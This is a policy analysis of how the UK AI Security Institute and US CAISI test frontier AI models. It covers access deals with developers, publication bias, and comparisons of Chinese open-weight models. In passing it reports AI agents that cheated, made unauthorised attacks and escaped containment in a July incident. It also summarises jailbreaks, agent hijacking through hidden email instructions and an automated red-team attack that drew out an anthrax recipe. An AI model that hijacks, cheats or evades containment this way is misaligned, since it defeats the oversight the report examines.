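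GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on the Doing Life range, which it failed to finish in ten attempts, may need checking. SC Media calls the two ranges in the July test DL-v1 and DL-v2, which could be versions of Doing Life. If they are, AISI should say whether the ten attempts used the faulty instructions.

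## Access, funding and ties to the developers being tested

AISI chose to publish an embarrassing account of its own July incident, but it may have less freedom to publish what it finds in a company's unreleased model, because it can test that model only if the company agrees. Taxpayers, not developers, fund the testing, but AISI still depends on developers for their models, enough time to study them and much of the information needed to interpret the results. It also does research with some of the companies it tests. These ties could distort the public record by affecting which results are published, even if every test is sound.

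### What developers control

A 2026 report from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, sorts outside access to AI models into three levels (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). Black-box access only lets an evaluator send the model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information and the ability to train the model further. White-box access covers everything, including the training data and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

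The access AISI requested in 2024, including regular talks with the company's engineers, falls mostly in the middle level. AISI didn't request weights or training data. Without the training data, it can't check whether a model was trained on tasks like those in its tests.

A developer that runs the model on its own computers could also record the AI Security Institute's prompts, learn what the tests contain and train its next model on them. The institute therefore seeks guarantees that developers won't log its tests, though it would struggle to verify that they comply.

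AISI also wants to see the company's test results so that it can calibrate its own. These can reveal a badly configured test, but they can influence the testers, who may look for errors only until their score matches the company's. AISI could prevent this by recording its result before anyone opens the company's.

In their public answers on testing, ministers have not promised AISI a minimum amount of time. AISI has considered doing most of its work on a "proxy", an earlier version similar to the one the company will release. That would give testers more time, but the results would apply to a model that customers never use, and AISI said it was still an open question how similar the two must be. Time with the final version matters most for safeguards, which developers may change after AISI tests them, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

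### Access by permission

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in an October 2025 answer that AISI evaluates models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), he told MPs in July 2026 that AISI gets early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He defended the voluntary system but didn't rule out a law.

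His list doesn't include xAI or Meta. In January, Narayan had answered a parliamentary question about whether AISI received those companies' latest models before release. He said the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it tests or can access, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The government gave the same reply in March to a question about AISI's assessment of Grok, xAI's model (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

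CAISI has been more open about its partners. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or no safeguards, which implies they sometimes don't. The announcement doesn't specify testing periods or who decides what CAISI may publish.

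In a June 2026 House of Lords debate, a minister said developers give AISI early access because they respect it, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, AISI could lose that access by losing their goodwill. After AISI published an account of Mythos 5 attacking real people, Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of British pre-release testing. But the US administration also blocked access for foreign testing bodies until October, so Anthropic's decision may not have been a response to AISI's findings.

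Early access doesn't let AISI stop a release either. In the same debate, a peer said AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5, Anthropic's version of Mythos for general use, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. Some of the weaknesses could reportedly have let users get instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the model but didn't address its findings. It's unclear from the exchange whether Anthropic acted recklessly, because it may have fixed the worst problems first. AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, so a rule against launching a model with any known weakness would have blocked all of them.

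### Washington's control over access

A company may also be unable to cooperate even if it wants to. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employs. Anthropic cut off every customer to avoid breaking the order, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. SC Media UK reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with nationality checks, while only approved organisations could use Mythos 5.

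AISI had already tested both models and was running Mythos 5 in late July. But a week after Fable 5 returned, Byrne said that the United States had delayed Britain's access to some advanced models (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). The Commons science committee warned the same month that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access, according to *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (Oxford Martin School, 2026).

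A British law requiring companies to hand over models wouldn't remove this obstacle, because a company can't obey both governments if American law forbids the transfer.

### Who sees the findings, and who publishes them

AISI aims to give developers its findings before they release a model. In March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament, Narayan said laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed a large number of vulnerabilities that AISI found before release, but he didn't say how many they had left unfixed.

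Security researchers also usually tell a software company about a flaw before they tell the public, but many set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish even if the company hasn't fixed it. AISI's description of its methods includes no such deadline and no rule on whether a developer may edit or block a report. Letting a company correct factual errors in a draft can make the report more accurate, but a right to approve the text would give the company control over unfavorable findings.

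Developers sometimes publish an institute's findings themselves. AISI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, appeared in OpenAI's report on the model. The developer can then choose which findings to include and how prominently to present them. AISI could guard against this by publishing its own summary on the same day.

Security can also be a good reason to withhold information. AISI's red team sent one chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave a recipe for weaponizing anthrax, according to The Star. The New York Times, which first published the article, agreed not to name the system for safety reasons. Naming it might have helped someone repeat the attack. But the secrecy also protected the developer, and the chatbot's users can't find out that it failed.

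### How sound tests can produce a biased record

Suppose an institute tests the safeguards of 30 models. Ten fail within a day and 20 hold, so the true failure rate is 33%. If half of the failures stay secret and all the other results are published, the public sees five failures among 25 models, or 20%. The published record then makes safeguards look better than they are, even though every result in it is correct.

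Selective publication can also exaggerate a model's ability. Suppose five models each have a 50% chance of finishing a cyber range on any attempt. The institute gives each model ten attempts and publishes only the highest of the five scores. That score will average 6.8 out of 10, because one of the five will probably have been lucky. A reader would conclude that the model succeeds about 68% of the time.

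Two pressures could affect AISI and CAISI. National security rules are most likely to hide the most dangerous findings, which would make the public record too reassuring, while an interest in striking results would make it too alarming. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out, and neither institute publishes enough for outsiders to measure them. AISI had tested over 30 models by October 2025, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models the public had never seen.

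The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, pools two years of testing and is the institute's first public analysis of trends. Pooling lets AISI use results that it doesn't want to publish individually, but readers still can't tell which tests it left out or whether including them would change the trend.

Medicine had a similar problem when companies published their successful drug trials but not their failed ones. Public registers now record many trials before they start, so a missing result is visible. AISI could keep a private register and publish each entry once the model has launched. An entry would give the dates of the test, the level of access, whether the developer had commented on the findings, and the reason for withholding any findings. The government's commercial objection is weak after launch, and an entry needn't contain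 dangerous details. Narayan named three companies that give AISI early access, so ministers evidently don't consider every such fact too sensitive to disclose.

### Joint research and money

AISI also helps developers make their models safer. It said in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its work on safeguards was meant both to inform governments and to help companies strengthen their systems. Whittaker dates the post to September 2025 in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. Anthropic and OpenAI had given AISI tools and details of their safeguards that weren't public. That December, Google DeepMind announced an agreement with AISI that extended their collaboration from testing to joint research and publications.

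Some companies also put money into the Alignment Project, an AISI fund that pays outside researchers to study how to keep AI systems under human control. Anthropic was among its first backers in 2025, and OpenAI joined in 2026. The fund had £27 million by February 2026, according to AISI.

This money pays for research grants, not AISI's tests. The government has backed AISI with £360 million, according to News Times' reprint of the New York Times article. AISI is therefore less financially dependent than a commercial auditor, whose client can hire someone else next year. The shared fund still gives AISI a reason to want good relations with two companies whose models it tests. AISI could publish each company's contribution and any conditions attached.

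AISI's help with developers' safeguards may be the bigger problem. Accountants have rules against auditing their own work, because people are reluctant to find fault with what they have done. If AISI suggests a fix and later reports that the safeguards work, it is partly judging its own advice. It could reduce this conflict by having the second test run by people who had no part in the first.

When the government changed AISI's name and remit in 2025, Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute warned against superficial checks that would give AI systems "a clean chit" before they were ready for defence use. She wanted independent evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". Dudfield, a spokesman for the fact-checking charity Full Fact, said the government was turning away from questions about training data and risked leaving decisions about it to the biggest internet platforms. The technology department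 answered that the institute's mandate was now "crystal clear", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025).

Khlaaf identified a real conflict, but her statement includes no example of AISI softening a finding. AISI's later reports on cheating and unauthorised attacks are good evidence that the companies don't control everything it publishes. They are weaker evidence that AISI never withholds findings, since the public wouldn't know about a suppressed one.

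Anyone can test a model that is on public sale, and the institutes needed no permission to download Kimi K3, so the usual reply to Khlaaf, that testing is impossible without cooperation, is too strong. The government made a version of that argument in 2025, when it said that working with the companies allowed it to run scientifically informed tests (Parallel Parliament). Cooperation gives the institutes access before release, a version without filters and explanations from the people who built the model.

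An institute with no industry partnerships could not have tested Mythos Preview. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. Khlaaf's objection is therefore strongest when applied to what happens after the test. AISI can depend on a company for access and still decide alone what to publish, if the company has agreed to this in advance. Publishing the terms of access would show whether the company has agreed.

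### The risk of letting outsiders in

Developers have security reasons to limit access. Hurel and colleagues describe seven risks. An attacker might steal the model, learn enough to rebuild it, tamper with it or bypass its safeguards. Someone might also expose the model by accident, have a password stolen or keep access after the test should have ended.

The example closest to an evaluation going wrong is from 2023, when Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Most of the other examples have little to do with outside evaluators, and the report itself describes some of the threats as hypothetical. Its evidence justifies careful controls but doesn't show that evaluators are a common source of leaks.

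Google supported the project behind *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, and staff from AI laboratories took part in its workshops. The paper's first recommendation is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation, even though a developer could use the dangers it lists as an excuse to refuse access. It also recommends giving evaluators only the access they need and ending it on a set date.

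The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits companies that sign it to give independent evaluators "sufficient" access, time and information. Hurel and colleagues note that there is no agreed definition of "sufficient", and they don't offer one. A developer can therefore formally comply while offering only a week of black-box testing.

Their report also has two limits that matter for AISI. It covers evaluation companies and independent researchers, not government bodies, and it concentrates on harm caused by people. In the July incident, AISI, a government body, failed to contain agents that were acting on their own. After that, a developer could reasonably ask how AISI would contain the model before handing over an unfiltered version.

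### Audits, registers and resident evaluators

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated British regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release. It argues that AISI has built world-class technical capacity but has no connection to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The EU's AI Office already has legal powers to demand information and evaluate general-purpose models, but RUSI reports that laboratories are reluctant to give the Office access because it is a regulator. A company that must hand over a model may stop volunteering the informal advice that helps testers get the best performance from it.

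In the United States, Illinois SB 315 requires audits from 2028, so developers won't be able to refuse all outside scrutiny. But if auditors check only whether a company followed its own safety plan, a company with a weak plan could pass without anyone measuring how well its model can hack. If the company also picks and pays the auditor, the auditor would depend on it financially, whereas AISI doesn't depend on the developers it tests for money.

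California's AB 1405 provides for a public register of AI auditors. A register can reduce the need to take a developer's word that its auditor is qualified and independent, but only if someone checks the entries and removes auditors who break the rules. Registration doesn't give an auditor the right to enter a laboratory or see a model, so it would work better alongside a law like Illinois's than as a substitute for one.

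Evaluators embedded in a laboratory would have more time and information than AISI gets now. They could follow a model through training, see the company's internal results and warn of problems long before launch. They might also notice dangerous uses of a model that the company never plans to sell. But they would still need the company's permission to be there, and perhaps to publish. Working beside the same engineers every day could also make them slower to criticise.

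Bank supervision suggests how to limit those problems. American regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, and a bank can't remove them over an unwelcome finding because the law gives them the right to be there. Embedded AI evaluators would need a similar right, an employer other than the developer, and freedom to report to the government without the developer's approval.

If a British evaluator worked inside an American laboratory, the model wouldn't have to leave the country, but the evaluator's nationality would still be a problem because the June order's ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States.

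## Whether British, American and other government assessments agree

The British and American institutes mostly agree on how well AI models can hack, which gives readers a way to check their results even without seeing the terms on which an institute gets a model. In July 2026, both institutes compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2. Their figures for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, appear to differ more, mainly because the institutes measured different things. But the institutes share software and some tests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

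### When a second result adds evidence

Suppose two testers each have a 20% chance of getting a yes-or-no question about a model wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated and they give the same answer, the chance that it is wrong is only about 6%. If half of each tester's 20% instead comes from a fault in software they share, which makes both wrong at once, that chance rises to about 14%, so the second tester still helps, but much less.

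American developers gave models with some protections switched off to both AISI and CAISI. CAISI also runs its agent tests with Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and uses the standard agent that comes with it. A bug in Inspect could therefore distort British and American scores in the same way.

The institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 counts as one result, not two. CAISI says they ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability relies on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

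AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was about equal to GPT-5.5 on expert CTFs has better confirmation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes scores for both models on a different set of 285 CTFs, from a platform at Arizona State University. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a gap that chance could easily explain (p is about 0.2). A quirk in AISI's challenges can't account for both results.

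### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the first report in September 2025. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

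The differences in security were much larger. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents running on leading American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

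In December, CAISI (2025) called Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, "in particular" in cyber and mathematics. That description undersells Kimi's result on the hacking benchmark CVE-Bench, where it scored 50.5%, compared with 36.7% for V3.1, the largest gain on any of the eight tests. The two models scored the same on Cybench, the other hacking benchmark.

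CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI found that the model did worse on several tests DeepSeek hadn't reported, including two whose tasks aren't public. CAISI said it had committed to its tests in advance, so it hadn't picked the ones on which the model did badly.

In July, CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. The table shows how these models did on CAISI's hacking tests.

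| Chinese model | Test | Score | Best American score listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Cybench | 40.0% | GPT-5, 73.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Cybench | 40.0% | GPT-5, 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | GPT-5.5, 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | GPT-5.5, 70.5% |

The 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro is less reliable than the other scores, because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks.

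### The charge of political bias

The harshest criticism of the 2025 report came from Hartford. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science" and argued that the US government was protecting American companies from free competitors. Hartford has a stake in the dispute because he makes uncensored open models.

Some of the official language supports him. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) attributed the phrase "adversary AI" to the report. NIST's announcement attributes it to Lutnick, but NIST also uses "adversary AI systems" when it lists what CAISI has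 to assess.

CAISI wrote in its report that including a model was not a claim that it was superior, and that CAISI's measurements had known methodological limitations, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. These caveats are hard to reconcile with Lutnick's claim that "American AI dominates".

The choice of models was openly political. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. CAISI has also tested many American models, including unreleased ones, but in its reports on China it uses them mainly as the standard that Chinese models fall short of. As a result, the public learns more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones, though the choice of models doesn't make any score wrong.

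Some of CAISI's scores favour Chinese models, which suggests the agency isn't determined to find against China. In 2025 it found that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best, but in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven tests. Two months later it found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried worked on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had recommended, and GLM-5.2 would have scored 5–10% lower without it.

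Hartford also wrote that CAISI hadn't compared DeepSeek with other open models. That is wrong, because CAISI compared it with gpt-oss, an open-weight model that he mentions elsewhere in his post as easy to jailbreak. But the criticism would be fair if applied to CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards, which compared it with other Chinese open-weight models and with closed American ones. The American models had their developers' filters switched on, while the Chinese models ran without extra filters, as they would for someone who downloaded them. This is a reasonable comparison of what users get, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from being Chinese and how much from being open. Including gpt-oss would have helped separate the two.

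His complaint about propaganda tests is also partly fair. CAISI measures how often a model's answers match the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. It asked GPT-5 the same questions, but a model that repeated the American government's talking points would still score well.

### Hosted services and downloaded models

Hartford's most important technical objection is that officials confused using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to servers in China, with downloading the weights and running them locally, which does not.

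NIST blurred this difference when it announced the 2025 report. It warned of risks to national security and cited a rise of nearly 1,000% in downloads as evidence that the models were spreading, but didn't explain that downloading a model avoids the risk of sending data to China. Hartford spends much of his post denying that the weights contain spyware, but NIST didn't claim that they did. The results on hijacking and jailbreaks also matter wherever the model runs, because an agent that obeys a malicious email is dangerous on an American company's server too.

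CAISI was clearer in 2026 about how it tested models. It downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran them on its own servers. It warned that tests through the companies' online services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

The institutes published their joint test of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's self-imposed deadline for releasing the weights, so they presumably tested a hosted version. Their finding that its safeguards didn't stop cyber-attacks applies to that version. Someone who later downloaded the weights could remove the safeguards anyway.

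### How far open-weight models trail

Both institutes measure the gap between open and closed models in months. They find the closed model that performs about as well as the open one and count the time between the two releases. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a separate estimate by the research group Epoch AI for a later model, GLM-5.3.

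| Source | Open-weight model | What the estimate covers | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including cyber | About 8 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CTFs | 5 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | More than 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All fields tested | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | CTFs | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 |
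| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 |

AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, taken together, were 4 to 7 months behind the best models, but not all of its own results fit that headline figure. On the cyber range The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best hacking models even then. DeepSeek's lag on that range must therefore be more than seven months.

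Measuring the gap in months also exaggerates small differences in ability. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so it trails by four months if it matches Opus 4.6 and by almost seven if it matches Opus 4.5. A slightly lower score can therefore add nearly three months to the gap.

The choice of subjects explains much of the difference between CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and AISI's five. CAISI gave equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, while AISI's figure covers only hacking.

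CAISI combines its tests with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek solves 50% of the time, these scores imply a 76% chance of success for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5.

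This lets CAISI compare models that didn't all take the same tests, but a single score doesn't show how uneven a model's abilities are. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, but DeepSeek solved less than half as many of the hacking challenges, so its overall score isn't a good guide to its hacking ability.

The institutes also count tokens differently. AISI allowed 2.5 million per attempt in its CTF comparison. CAISI allowed one million "weighted" tokens, in which text the model writes counts in full but text it reads counts for much less. A model that wrote 100,000 tokens and read 5 million, only 200,000 of them new, would use 246,000 of CAISI's allowance. The headline numbers therefore don't show which institute allowed more. The limit doesn't seem to have determined AISI's result, though, because GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same closed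 models when AISI raised it to 50 million.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that CAISI's chart in the DeepSeek V4 Pro report showed the gap between American and Chinese models widening, whereas an index from the company Artificial Analysis showed it holding roughly steady. The Decoder suspected that CAISI had a political agenda. But CAISI's next report put GLM-5.2 six months behind American models overall, closer than DeepSeek V4 Pro had been.

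The gap may have changed since. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Mozilla estimated the gap at three to six months in September 2026, and that tighter export controls and other restrictions could widen it to nine. The nine-month figure is a projection rather than a test result.

Either a large or a small gap between American and Chinese models could suit Washington. A large gap makes American companies look good, while a small one strengthens the case for export controls. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. A more precise estimate of the gap probably wouldn't settle that argument. It would be more useful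 to defenders, who want to know how soon attackers will have a model like Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Defenders should plan for the shorter estimates, because being late would harm them more than being ready early.

### What outsiders can repeat

Outsiders can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. CAISI makes this easier by listing its settings, its token budgets and the compressed format in which it ran GLM-5.2. Several of its benchmarks are also public, including ExploitBench, the set of Chrome flaws.

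Outsiders don't have access to The Last Ones range, CAISI's private programming test PortBench, or the questions CAISI uses to test safeguards. The cost of running the model needn't be a barrier. AISI calculated that a full attempt at The Last Ones with DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost $1.19 at the developer's prices, so ten would cost about $12.

Hartford objects that nobody can verify results from private tests. He is right, but developers can train on public tests. The best approach is to use both, as CAISI does. It checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's and DeepSeek's published scores on a public science test, then ran private tests that the companies couldn't have prepared for.

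ExploitBench is the closest thing to a repeated cyber test. When its creators ran it, Mythos Preview completed nine times as many exploits as GPT-5.5. CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect and also gave credit for partial progress. Mythos Preview again scored higher, with 57.2% of the available points to GPT-5.5's 40.7%. The two teams agree on the order, but CAISI's result doesn't confirm the size of the lead because they used different measures.

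Even CAISI's own results on this test vary a little. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, plus or minus 0.9 points, in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 later that month. CAISI doesn't explain the change.

Other groups have tested Chinese open models with their own methods. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the frontier on capability but far behind on safety. This is consistent with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop exploits. But nobody appears to have published a full rerun of an AISI or CAISI assessment with the same tasks and settings.

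AISI could release The Last Ones once the test no longer distinguishes between the best models. That may be soon, since at least five models have now finished it. Outsiders could then check AISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on the original network. Attackers could also practise on it, so AISI would first have to check that it taught them nothing new.

### Attempts to agree on methods

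Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, belong to a network of AI institutes that was founded in November 2024. In December 2025 it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In 2026 it has produced shared guidance but no common set of scores.

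According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agreed in February 2026 that testers should decide what they want to measure before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, check for errors and report how uncertain their results are. They also agreed that testers should consider how models behave in different languages.

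The members couldn't agree on how much information to share or how flexible a standard report should be. They also didn't settle how to test a complete AI product rather than just the model inside it. The first two questions matter most when comparing British and American results, because without a standard report each institute decides which details to include.

The network published fuller guidance in July. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells testers to score all models by the same rules, but lets them adapt the prompts to each model when measuring its best performance. It also asks them to keep complete logs and record whether safeguards were on.

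However, the guidance doesn't cover safeguard tests or how to interpret results, and it leaves most problems specific to agent tests to other documents. Agents produced nearly all of AISI's main cyber results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will give particular attention to agents next.

One piece of the advice would also make scores from small sets of tasks less precise. NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the tasks to tune the prompts and keeping 20–30% for the final score. For the 70 CTFs in AISI's open-weight comparison, that would leave 14 to 21. A score of 70% on 21 tasks has a standard error of about 10 points, too large to separate most leading models. However, NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of tuning tasks matters more than their share.

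Developers can reasonably complain that, without a standard, the same model gets several different scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked two months behind in its developer's tests and eight months behind in CAISI's. Results can differ even on the same test. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, agent software and token budget.

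If every institute ran identical tests, those differences would disappear, but any flaw in the tests would affect every institute's results. It would be better to standardise what they report and let them keep different tasks. AISI and CAISI could start by stating their token budgets in the same unit.
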